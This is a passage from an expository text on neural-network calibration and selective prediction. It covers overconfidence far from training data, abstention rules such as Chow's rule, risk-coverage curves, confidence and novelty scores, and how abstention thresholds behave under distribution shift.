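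With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. A network that drifts towards these values will abstain. An ordinary classifier drifts towards equal confidence in all ten classes but still has to pick one.

On four image datasets, Kang and colleagues compared the reward predictor with an ordinary classifier and with an ideal version calibrated on the shifted images. All three earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift grew, the reward predictor and the ideal version abstained more often. The ordinary classifier never abstained, so every success it lost became an error, whereas the reward predictor turned some of its lost successes into fallbacks. Under strong shift, the reward predictor earned substantially more than the ordinary classifier, and the gap between it and the ideal version was small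 by comparison. Kang and colleagues add that their method is probably not the best available for abstention.

Whether the default is cautious depends on the training data. For a class that makes up a share *q* of the training data, the best constant prediction of the reward is *q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 4, which is positive when *q* exceeds 0.8. If 90% of the training post went to one district, the network's predicted reward for that district would drift towards 0.5 on unfamiliar envelopes, and it would send them there instead of to the clerk.

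### How both results can be true

Hein and colleagues scale an input up without limit while keeping its direction. Kang and colleagues mostly keep the pixel values in their usual range and change what the picture contains. Their mathematical analysis also assumes inputs of length at most 1. In the simplified networks they analyse, doubling the input doubles the output, apart from any final bias, so a large enough input would offset any shrinking of the signals.

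Hein and colleagues' own measurements fit both accounts. The table gives the average confidence of three ordinary networks on several kinds of images.

| Network trained on | Familiar test images | Another dataset | Noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.82 (mainly letters) | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.73 (small photographs) | 0.72 | 1.00 |
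| Small photographs | 0.95 | 0.80 (house numbers) | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, but it stays far above 0.1, the value for probability spread evenly over ten classes. The network trained on photographs gives house numbers an average confidence of 0.80, though none of its ten classes is a number. A fall in confidence doesn't prove that a network is calibrated, because accuracy can fall much further.

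Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs with many dimensions, such as images with thousands of pixels. An image can change in many directions that the network's weights barely respond to, and the signals then shrink. A network with one or two inputs has few such directions, so an extreme input value is likely to push its output to an extreme.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with single-input networks trained to compute *x*² from examples between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network roughly continues the line 6*x* − 9, so at *x* = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, and its error keeps growing as *x* increases. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smoother relative of ReLUs that is standard in transformers, also had errors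 that grew without limit. At *x* = 200, the GELU network gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

From such cases, Rocha and colleagues conclude that unlimited divergence is a problem of networks that output an unrestricted number and have no normalization layers, which rescale the internal signals to a standard size. They point out that softmax probabilities can't diverge, because they always lie between 0 and 1. The scores behind those probabilities can still diverge, however, and the classifier's confidence then approaches 1, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

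A classifier's confidence on extreme inputs depends largely on its type of normalization. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales the signals separately for each input, keeps the scores bounded however large the input is. Batch normalization may not, because the adjustments it learns from the training data may not suit an extreme input. Even bounded scores can produce misleadingly high confidence. With two classes, for example, a difference of 7 between their scores gives a confidence of 0.999.

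Rocha and colleagues consider the drift to a constant in some respect more dangerous than divergence, because a plausible mid-range value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. How far this holds depends on what else the model outputs. If a classifier drifts towards equal confidence in every class, its low confidence is a warning, but a network trained only to predict a number gives no such warning. If such a network estimates the weight of parcels from photographs, people would immediately catch an estimate of minus 400 kilograms, but they may not notice that it returns the average, 2 kilograms, for every unfamiliar parcel until a van is overloaded.

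### Networks that lose confidence by design

Hein and colleagues first tried training networks to spread their confidence evenly over the classes when shown noise, including noise altered to raise the confidence. For the digit network, average confidence on noise fell from 0.46 to 0.10, with almost no loss of accuracy on digits. On letters, which look much more like digits, confidence fell only from 0.82 to 0.75. The training also didn't remove the certainty far from the data. The network trained on small photographs still reached 99.9% confidence when noise was scaled up enough, typically by a factor of 45, compared with 8 without this training.

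A guarantee requires changing the architecture. Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and compute its score from the squares of the network's last internal signals, multiplied by positive weights. Far from the data, the ordinary scores grow in proportion to *a*, but the extra score grows in proportion to *a*². Suppose we add an extra class with a score of 0.2*a*² − 4 to the two classes from the earlier example. At *a* = 5 its score is 1, while the highest score is 10. Its score becomes the highest at about *a* = 12, and by *a* = 20 it is 76, while the other two are 40 and 21.

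Their method, PreLoad, also trains the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images. Rashid and colleagues tested it with a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar images. On random inputs scaled up 10,000 times, ordinary networks accepted at least 99% and PreLoad accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, PreLoad reduced the share accepted by networks trained on the ten-class set of small photographs from 51% to 6%. An extra class trained on the same unrelated images, but without the squares, did equally well on the realistic images, but its results far from the data varied widely between training runs. The squares therefore seem to provide the guarantee far from the data, while the improvement on realistic images comes from the extra training data.

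Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, use two networks. One is an ordinary classifier, and the other estimates the probability *r* that the input is familiar. With *K* classes, the final confidence in class *y* is

*p*(*y*) = *r* · *p*_classifier(*y*) + (1 − *r*)/*K*.

If the classifier is 99% confident but *r* is 0.2, the final confidence with ten classes is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.28. The second network's last layer has only negative weights, and the signals they multiply are never negative. When an extreme input makes those signals grow, *r* falls towards 0 and the final confidence approaches 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. The system classified 94.99% of small photographs correctly, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network.

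The second network also limits how much an attacker can raise its confidence. Meinke and colleagues considered changes of up to 1% of the brightness range in each pixel of an unfamiliar image. They measured how often a familiar photograph receives a higher confidence than an image of a house number. Without an attack, this happened 94% of the time with the ordinary network and 98% with theirs. Under attack, the ordinary network's figure fell to 0.3%, while theirs provably stays above 53%, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

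A third approach is to use a Bayesian network, which keeps a range of plausible weights and averages their predictions, so it is less confident where they disagree. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, explain why this only partly solves the problem. Along a ray, the average score grows in proportion to *a* and the variance between the plausible scores in proportion to *a*², so the standard deviation grows as fast as the average. Confidence depends on the ratio of the average to the standard deviation, so it levels off below 1, but possibly still high. Kristiadi and colleagues add a component whose variance grows in proportion to *a*³. The ratio then shrinks like 1/√*a*, and the prediction approaches an even spread across the classes. The component has almost no effect near the training data,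 and engineers can add it after training.

All three guarantees concern the limit of very large inputs. They don't determine how fast confidence falls as inputs grow, and most inputs a postcode reader receives, such as smudged digits and foreign handwriting, are not very large.

### Calibration as the shift increases

For these moderate shifts, researchers have to measure calibration. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under distribution shift. They tested both accuracy and calibration on classification tasks, and later studies adopted their tests.

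Rashid and colleagues, for example, measured expected calibration error on rotated digits and increasingly damaged photographs. This measure groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a network is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, its expected calibration error is 30 points. As the photographs became more damaged, an ordinary network's calibration error grew more than any other method's. A version of PreLoad did best on digits rotated by more than 30 degrees. The best method on the damaged photographs was outlier exposure, which trains a network to spread its confidence evenly across the possible answers when it is shown unrelated images. Outlier exposure doesn't guarantee anything about confidence on inputs far from the training data.

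*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) extended such tests to models that predict numbers. Each model had to give an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The study tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at three grades of shift. The first grade used test data like the training data. In the second, the "soft" shift, the test data overlapped with the training data but leaned towards one end of the range. The third, the "hard" shift, tested the models in conditions absent from training, such as a power plant on days hotter than any in its records or an engine with a new kind of fault.

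The table shows how often five of the methods' intervals contained the true value, and how wide they were under hard shift as a share of the full range of values.

| Method | Familiar data | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with conformal calibration | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
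| Boosted trees with conformal calibration | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |

Conformal calibration adjusts a model's intervals according to its errors on data held back from training. It guarantees that the intervals contain the true value 95% of the time on average, but only if the new data resemble the held-back data. Under hard shift, each of the 11 methods that always gave an interval captured the true value between 40% and 75% of the time on average. Under soft shift, the deep ensemble's intervals contained the true value 91% of the time overall, but only 81% in the part of the data where they did worst, which on three datasets was the part furthest from the training data.

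Each type of model failed differently. Models built from decision trees repeat their last learned value for any input beyond the training range. On one dataset, they had to predict the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in training. Two of the tree-based models predicted an average of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value they had learned for the most heavily glazed training buildings, while the true average was 25.4. Their intervals did not change either, and the intervals of all five tree-based methods that always answered contained the true value at most 4% of the time. Rocha and colleagues warn about this kind of plausible constant, and here a narrow interval makes it look reliable.

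Gaussian processes are statistical models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, so their intervals widen instead. How much they widen depends on a setting that the training data cannot determine for distant inputs. With one common setting, the intervals contained every true value in a dataset on ship engines, but they were twice as wide as the full range of values and therefore useless.

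Tests run before the shift did not predict these failures. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on data like its training data, and the improvement they saw there had almost no correlation (0.04) with the improvement under hard shift. In one test, the models trained on air-quality readings taken on an Italian street before December, then predicted readings through the winter. The Gaussian process's intervals contained between 69% and 74% of the true values in each month from December to March, compared with at least 93% on held-back data from before December.

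The remaining method uses conformal calibration but gives more weight to held-back cases that resemble the new input, and it abstains when too few cases resemble it. Under hard shift it abstained on 85% of cases on average. On the winter air-quality data, its interval contained the true value in about 30% of cases (success), it abstained in about 68% (fallback), and its interval missed the true value in about 2% (error). The methods that always answered had error rates between 8 and 29% on the same data. On a concrete-strength dataset, the abstaining method answered only 3% of cases, and a third of those intervals missed the true value.

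A badly calibrated model can still help decide which cases to pass on to a person. A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, five in this benchmark, and its intervals widen where the networks disagree. Under hard shift the intervals were much too narrow overall, but they were usually wider where the errors were larger, with a typical rank correlation of 0.65. An operator would have to choose a width threshold, but sending the cases above it to a person would catch many of the worst errors, even though the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

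## How does a model decide when not to answer?

A postcode reader that can abstain needs a predictor, which proposes a postcode for every envelope, and a selector, which decides whether to use that postcode or leave the envelope for the clerk. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. Most selectors give each prediction a score, such as the predictor's confidence, and accept the prediction if the score reaches a threshold. The designer must choose both the score and the threshold.

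### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If a prediction is right with probability *p*, using it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. This is no more than the cost of abstaining if 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or

*p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote about character recognition in 1957. In the first section, a misdirected letter counted ten times as much as a letter in the clerk's tray, so *c* is 0.1 and the reader should sort an envelope only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. That section used this ratio to decide whether to switch off the whole machine, whereas Chow's rule applies it to each envelope. The previous section's threshold of 0.8 follows the same rule, with *c* = 1/5.

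The rule requires the true probability *p*. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Chow with the result that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the highest one is the optimal score for deciding whether to answer. If they are not calibrated, 1 − *c* is the wrong threshold for that score. A reader that is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 will sort many envelopes that should have gone to the clerk.

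Miscalibrated confidence can still rank predictions correctly. If a fault halves every confidence, halving the threshold selects the same envelopes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that accuracy at a given coverage depends only on the order of the scores. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful order, however. A reader that is right on 90% of its envelopes and gives every one a confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which envelopes to pass on.

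It can also be hard to put a number on how bad an error is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that can disengage, and lets the operator set a maximum error rate instead. An operator can also start from the coverage, for example if the clerk has time for only 200 envelopes a day. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) studies language models that check scientific claims. It assumes that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting it and that abstaining carries no penalty (*c* = 0). Chow's rule would then permit an answer only when it was certain to be right, so the paper minimises the error rate at a given coverage. Accuracy varied little between the six models tested, but abstaining on low-confidence claims reduced errors substantially at moderate coverage.

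### The risk-coverage curve

Lowering the confidence threshold increases coverage (the share of cases the model answers) and usually also selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. You can compute one by hand by sorting the predictions from most to least confident and accepting them one at a time. The ten readings below are invented.

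| Accepted so far | Confidence of the latest | Latest reading | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
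| 9 | 0.58 | right | 90% | 2/9 = 22% |
| 10 | 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

Abstaining more often does not always reduce selective risk. When the reader cuts its coverage from 70% to 40%, its selective risk rises from 14% to 25%, because it discards three correct readings and keeps the confident mistake.

The area under the curve, usually called AURC, summarises all the thresholds in one number, and lower is better. Here it is roughly the average of the last column, 15.3%. The best possible average for a reader that gets three in ten wrong is 6.5%, which requires the three errors to have the lowest confidences. Random confidences would give about 30%.

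*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that the area depends on the reader's accuracy as well as the order of its scores. A reader with one error in ten and random confidences would have an area of about 10%, better than 15.3%, even though its confidences are useless. The paper therefore tries to isolate the quality of the ranking. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends the raw area because it counts undetected errors, and an operator benefits equally whether the network avoids an error or the selector catches it. The raw area is more useful for deciding which complete system to buy, while the ranking alone is more useful for choosing a score to attach to a network already in use.

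### A threshold that limits the error rate

At a threshold of 0.95, the reader in the table makes no errors, but three correct readings are weak evidence of its accuracy. A reader that misreads 60% of such envelopes would still get three in a row right about 6% of the time.

Geifman and El-Yaniv give a method that takes such luck into account. The operator sets a target risk *r** and an acceptable probability *δ* of missing it, and provides *m* labelled cases that the network did not train on. The method then searches for the lowest threshold it can certify:

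1. Sort the cases by score and try the middle score as the threshold.
2. Count the accepted cases, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
3. Find the error rate *b* at which *k* or fewer errors in *n* cases would be very unlikely, by solving Σ C(*n*, *j*) *bʲ*(1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *δ* / ⌈log₂ *m*⌉, where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k*.
4. If *b* is below *r**, try a lower threshold. Otherwise, try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time.

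For *m* cases, the search takes ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ steps. Each step is another chance of a lucky result, so the method divides the allowed failure probability *δ* by the number of steps. With 25,000 cases and *δ* = 0.001, there are 15 steps, each with an allowed failure probability of 1/15,000. Even if the network made no errors, the selector would need to accept at least 476 cases to certify a 2% risk, because 0.98⁴⁷⁶ is about 1/15,000.

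One test of the method used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with about 25,000 images to choose the thresholds and about 25,000 others to test them. Each image's score was the network's highest softmax probability. In one version of the task, an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the network's five best guesses.

| Task | Target risk | Coverage in the test | Selective risk in the test |
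|---|---|---|---|
| Five guesses | 1% | 38.1% | 0.85% |
| Five guesses | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |
| Five guesses | 5% | 88.5% | 4.64% |
| One guess | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| One guess | 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% |
| One guess | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |

With five guesses per image and a 2% error target, the model was right on 58.2% of images, wrong on 1.1%, and declined to answer on the other 40.7%. The guarantee of meeting the error target holds with 99.9% probability for new images from the same source, but not if the inputs change.

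The guarantee is also an average over all the answers, so the error rate for some groups of cases can be much higher. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bound but sets a separate threshold for each group of questions, defined for example by topic and difficulty. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, two small language models stayed within the error limit for every group in all 500 trials, but they answered between 22 and 37 percentage points fewer questions than with a single threshold.

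The bound is valid for any score, even a useless one, but a poor score reduces coverage. With random scores, no threshold could meet an error target much below the overall error rate.

### Scores for ambiguous and novel inputs

An input can be hard because it is *ambiguous* or because it is *novel*. An ambiguous input is of a familiar kind but fits more than one answer, like a hurried stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. A novel input is out-of-distribution, like a Thai character given to a model trained on digits. Training on more digits will not settle what the stroke was meant to be, but training on Thai characters would help with the Thai character. Most scores used to decide when not to answer detect one of these problems better than the other.

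The **highest softmax probability** needs no extra computation, because the classifier already produces it. It falls when two classes are both plausible, so it suits ambiguous inputs. Some selectors instead use the gap between the two highest probabilities, which can rank inputs differently. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of one image with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first has the higher top probability, but the second has the larger gap, 0.32 against 0.21. If the probabilities are calibrated, Chow's rule ranks the first image higher. Otherwise, only a test on labelled cases can show which ranking is better.

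Rounding can also spoil the softmax score. If one class leads by 20 points, its probability differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, and a standard 32-bit number stores it as exactly 1. A lead of 30 gives the same stored value, so the selector can't rank the two cases. Jaeger and colleagues tested a transformer trained on ten classes of small photographs. Right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones 86% of the time at 32-bit precision and 95% of the time at 64-bit precision.

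**Energy** uses the raw scores *fₖ* from which softmax computes its probabilities:

energy score = log Σ *e*^*fₖ*.

The energy score also takes almost no extra computation. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, whereas energy also depends on their overall level, which may drop when the input has no familiar features. The invented scores below cover only the digits 7 and 1.

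| Input | Score for 7 | Score for 1 | Highest softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.98 | 6.0 |
| Stroke that could be 1 or 7 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
| Thai character | 2 | −2 | 0.98 | 2.0 |

A selector that uses softmax scores would send the ambiguous stroke to the clerk but accept the Thai character. If it used energy scores instead, it would reject the Thai character but rate the ambiguous stroke as more acceptable than the clear 7.

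**Mahalanobis distance** compares an input's features, the network's last internal signals before the class scores, with those of the training data. For each class, the designer computes the average feature vector *μ*. A matrix Σ describes how features vary within classes. The squared distance from an input with features *z* to a class is

(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*),

and the selector uses the distance to the nearest class. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. An input 4 units from the average along the first feature has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4, and one 3 units away along the second has 9/1 = 9. The second input counts as stranger because that feature normally varies less. The method needs one pass over the training data and access to the network's internal signals, which companies that rent out a model often don't provide.

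**Disagreement within an ensemble** can in principle separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones. Suppose half the networks in an ensemble assign a 100% probability to a digit being a 1, and the other half assign a 100% probability to it being a 7. The average probability is 50% for each, the same as if every network had assigned 50% to each. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, distinguishes the two cases. The entropy of the average is 1 bit in both, but the average entropy of the individual networks is 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. Subtracting the second measure from the first gives the disagreement, which is 1 bit in the first case and 0 in the second. An ambiguous input should produce little disagreement and a novel one more, but Jaeger and colleagues found no such clear separation in practice.

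An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a variant that takes less computation and compares versions of one network saved at different points in its training. Another variant, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network many times with random neurons switched off. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this method on ImageNet, with the network making one guess per image and answering for 60% of the images. The error rate on those answers was more than 20% when Monte Carlo dropout was used to choose which images to answer, and 10% when the highest softmax probability was used.

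A **trained abstain option** makes abstention one of the network's outputs. In Deep Gamblers, the network divides a stake between the classes and a reserve. The part on the right class is multiplied by a fixed payoff, the reserve is returned unchanged and the rest is lost. With a payoff of 3, a network that puts 0.8 on one digit and keeps 0.2 in reserve ends up with 2.6 if the digit is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Training maximises the logarithm of the return, which encourages the network to hold more in reserve on inputs it often gets wrong. This method requires retraining the network, and what it learns about when to abstain may not carry over to new conditions. On tissue slides like those in training, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AURC of 0.4% for the reserve and 1.0% for an ordinary network's softmax confidence. On shifted slides, the reserve did worse, with 22% against 14%.

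Softmax and energy scores need a fixed list of classes, which a captioning model doesn't have. Sarkar and colleagues score each caption with a separate model that measures how well text matches a picture, on the theory that a separately trained model is unlikely to give a wrong caption a high score. The raw scores were unstable, so the method also uses captions of similar pictures from a database and compares each caption with close alternatives.

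### Is novelty the right thing to detect?

Researchers often test energy, Mahalanobis distance and similar scores on how well they separate familiar inputs from novel ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that an operator needs to stop wrong answers, and that novelty is a poor substitute for error because a network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly. When they doubled the brightness of photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected every brightened photograph would discard four right answers for each wrong one.

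A network may also get a familiar input wrong. Guérin and colleagues used the known labels of their test sets to simulate a perfect novelty detector. In most tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, even when the unfamiliar inputs belonged to new classes and every answer to them was therefore wrong. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar inputs were altered versions of familiar pictures.

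The share of errors that a novelty detector misses depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a model reads 1,000 envelopes, 10 of them novel, and misreads all 10 along with 6% of the other 990. It makes about 69 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches only the 10 on novel envelopes.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept that an operator may want to detect novelty, but argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores measure something else. Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are unusual, while softmax and energy scores measure whether the network is unsure which of its own labels to apply.

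Scores meant to detect novel inputs can miss them. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Familiar inputs can also look novel. Photographs that contain several objects tend to get low confidence because more than one label fits, and confidence-based scores told them apart from pictures of new classes only about 60% of the time. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

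Li, Lu and colleagues tested whether a better score could solve the problem by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. A real detector doesn't have the novel images to train on. The classifier still made mistakes, even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, so some of the information it needed was missing or hard to extract. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful features improved its ranking by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful features differed between sets of novel images, so a designer can't choose them in advance.

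They also argue that ensembles and extra classes don't remove the difficulty. With unlimited familiar data, all the networks in an ensemble would agree, although novel inputs would still exist. An extra class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the novel inputs that arrive later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It detected bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice.

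Some bad results for novelty detectors come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on scanned documents, and it ranked only 33% of pairs of familiar and novel documents correctly, worse than chance. The test had counted memos as novel although the network had trained on memos. Retraining the network without memos raised the figure to 91%. The corrected tests still support Li, Lu and colleagues. In 19 settings without this fault, a classifier trained on labelled familiar and novel examples ranked 87 to 100% of pairs correctly, and detectors without such labels did not match it.

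The case for detecting novelty is strongest when an input belongs to none of the network's classes. *Monitizer* (2024) argues that a network's answer to an unfamiliar input is unreliable however confident the network is. If the input is a Thai character, for example, any digit the reader gives is wrong. A novelty alarm is also useful when the answer happens to be correct, because an operator who measured the reader's error rate on ordinary mail has no evidence that the same rate applies to foreign mail. These are reasons to detect novelty as well as likely errors, but not to judge a selector only by how well it detects novelty.

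### Recent comparisons

The highest softmax probability is hard to beat at detecting a model's errors. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with scores from several fields and found none that did better across a realistic range of shifts. With a transformer trained on 100 classes of small photographs, softmax probability had an AURC (lower is better) of 6.9% on damaged photographs, against 8.3% for Mahalanobis distance. On new varieties of familiar classes, the figures were 7.0% and 15.8%. Mahalanobis distance did better, at 21.9% against 23.8%, when the test included similar photographs of new classes. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise reports that methods tuned to detect novelty generally do worse at detecting errors.

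In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) mixed familiar and novel images in one test and counted every accepted novel image as an error. They also tried selectors with two thresholds, which accept a prediction only if a familiarity score and the softmax confidence are both high enough. The table gives the AURC for two networks. "Near" novel images resemble the familiar ones, and "far" novel images are more clearly different.

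| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | 100 classes of small photographs, near | 100 classes of small photographs, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 24.1% | 9.8% | 20.3% | 36.8% |
| Energy | 35.6% | 21.4% | 20.6% | 34.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.2% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 46.5% |
| Softmax and energy | 24.1% | 9.8% | 19.8% | 34.2% |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis distance | 22.6% | 7.7% | 20.2% | 35.5% |

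Energy alone beats softmax in only one column, and Mahalanobis distance alone beats it in none. Adding either to softmax helps most with the far images, where a novelty score can detect inputs that softmax confidence misses. Near images remain difficult for every combination.

The two-score results are optimistic because the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage was chosen using the test answers. Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a stricter test with softmax and a novelty score called ReAct. They chose the thresholds using one set of novel photographs, then tested the selector with handwritten digits as the novel inputs. They measured the result with an F1 score, which is high only if most accepted answers are right and the selector accepts most of the familiar images that the network gets right. Softmax alone scored 24.4 out of 100, ReAct alone 24.9 and the two together 26.0. The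 two together would have scored 31.9 if the thresholds had been chosen on the digits, so choosing them on the wrong kind of novel input lowered the result by 5.9 points, more than combining the scores raised it.

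## Does an abstention rule still work after the inputs change?

An abstention threshold that works on ordinary post can fail when the mix of envelopes changes, even if the reader handles each kind exactly as before. Suppose the post office chooses a threshold using 1,000 ordinary envelopes, 800 printed and 200 handwritten. In December the proportions reverse. In January, 100 of the handwritten envelopes also have Thai addresses. The numbers below are invented.

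| Kind of envelope | Ordinary post: received / answered / wrong | December | January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 800 / 700 / 4 | 200 / 175 / 1 | 200 / 175 / 1 |
| Handwritten in English | 200 / 100 / 12 | 800 / 400 / 48 | 700 / 350 / 42 |
| Handwritten in Thai | none | none | 100 / 50 / 50 |
| Selective risk | 16/800 = 2.0% | 49/575 = 8.5% | 93/575 = 16.2% |

In December the reader still misreads 12% of the handwritten envelopes it answers, but these now make up most of its answers. In January it also receives Thai envelopes, which it can't read, and its confidence is high enough that it answers half of them. If the post office knew the proportion of each kind of envelope in December, it could calculate that month's 8.5% error rate from its old records. It could not have predicted January's 16.2% from them, because they contain no Thai envelopes.

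### Groups that gain little from abstention

Raising the threshold may do little for the group that causes most of the errors. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five datasets that contain a misleading clue. In one, a set of chest x-rays, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube because that is the usual treatment. A network can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

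They divided each dataset into groups by right answer and clue, then raised the threshold and tracked the accuracy of the remaining answers. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy on the group that each network handled worst did not always rise. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, halving the overall coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. On the x-rays and two other datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. It fell on photographs of celebrities, because the network was more likely to be wrong about this group when it was more confident.

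Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*, which equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale that starts at 0 for a coin toss and has no upper limit. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred on 1, the network gets 84% of the group right, and abstaining whenever confidence is below 1 raises accuracy on the remaining answers to 96%. If the curve is centred on −0.5, the network gets 31% right, and the same rule lowers accuracy to 18% because it discards a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. For bell curves, abstention raises accuracy in any group that starts above 50% and lowers it in any group that starts below.

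A shift that makes the worst group more common can therefore raise selective risk at every threshold. Jones and colleagues got better results with a training method that focuses on whichever group is doing worst. With this method, accuracy was similar across groups before any abstention, and abstention improved it in every group. The method requires group labels during training, and the post office would have these only if it had identified the groups beforehand.

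### Scores and evidence under shift

How well a threshold works also depends on how well the confidence score ranks answers when familiar and shifted inputs are mixed. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) evaluated confidence scores on mixtures of familiar inputs, altered inputs from known classes and inputs from new classes, counting all wrong answers equally. They argue that softmax confidence is unreliable because rescaling the model's raw scores can change how it ranks answers without changing the answers.

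Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by the same positive number leaves its answers unchanged but can reorder its softmax confidences. Suppose one input's top raw score leads a single rival by 1, with the other classes far behind, and another input's top score leads three rivals by 1.5 each. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.60, but tripling the raw scores changes them to 0.95 and 0.97. Liang and colleagues propose confidence scores based on margins between raw scores, such as the gap between the top two, which rank inputs the same way at any scale. They report that these were more reliable across a range of datasets and networks. However, they compared whole risk-coverage curves and left the choice of threshold to later work, so their results don't show whether a threshold chosen before a shift still works afterwards.

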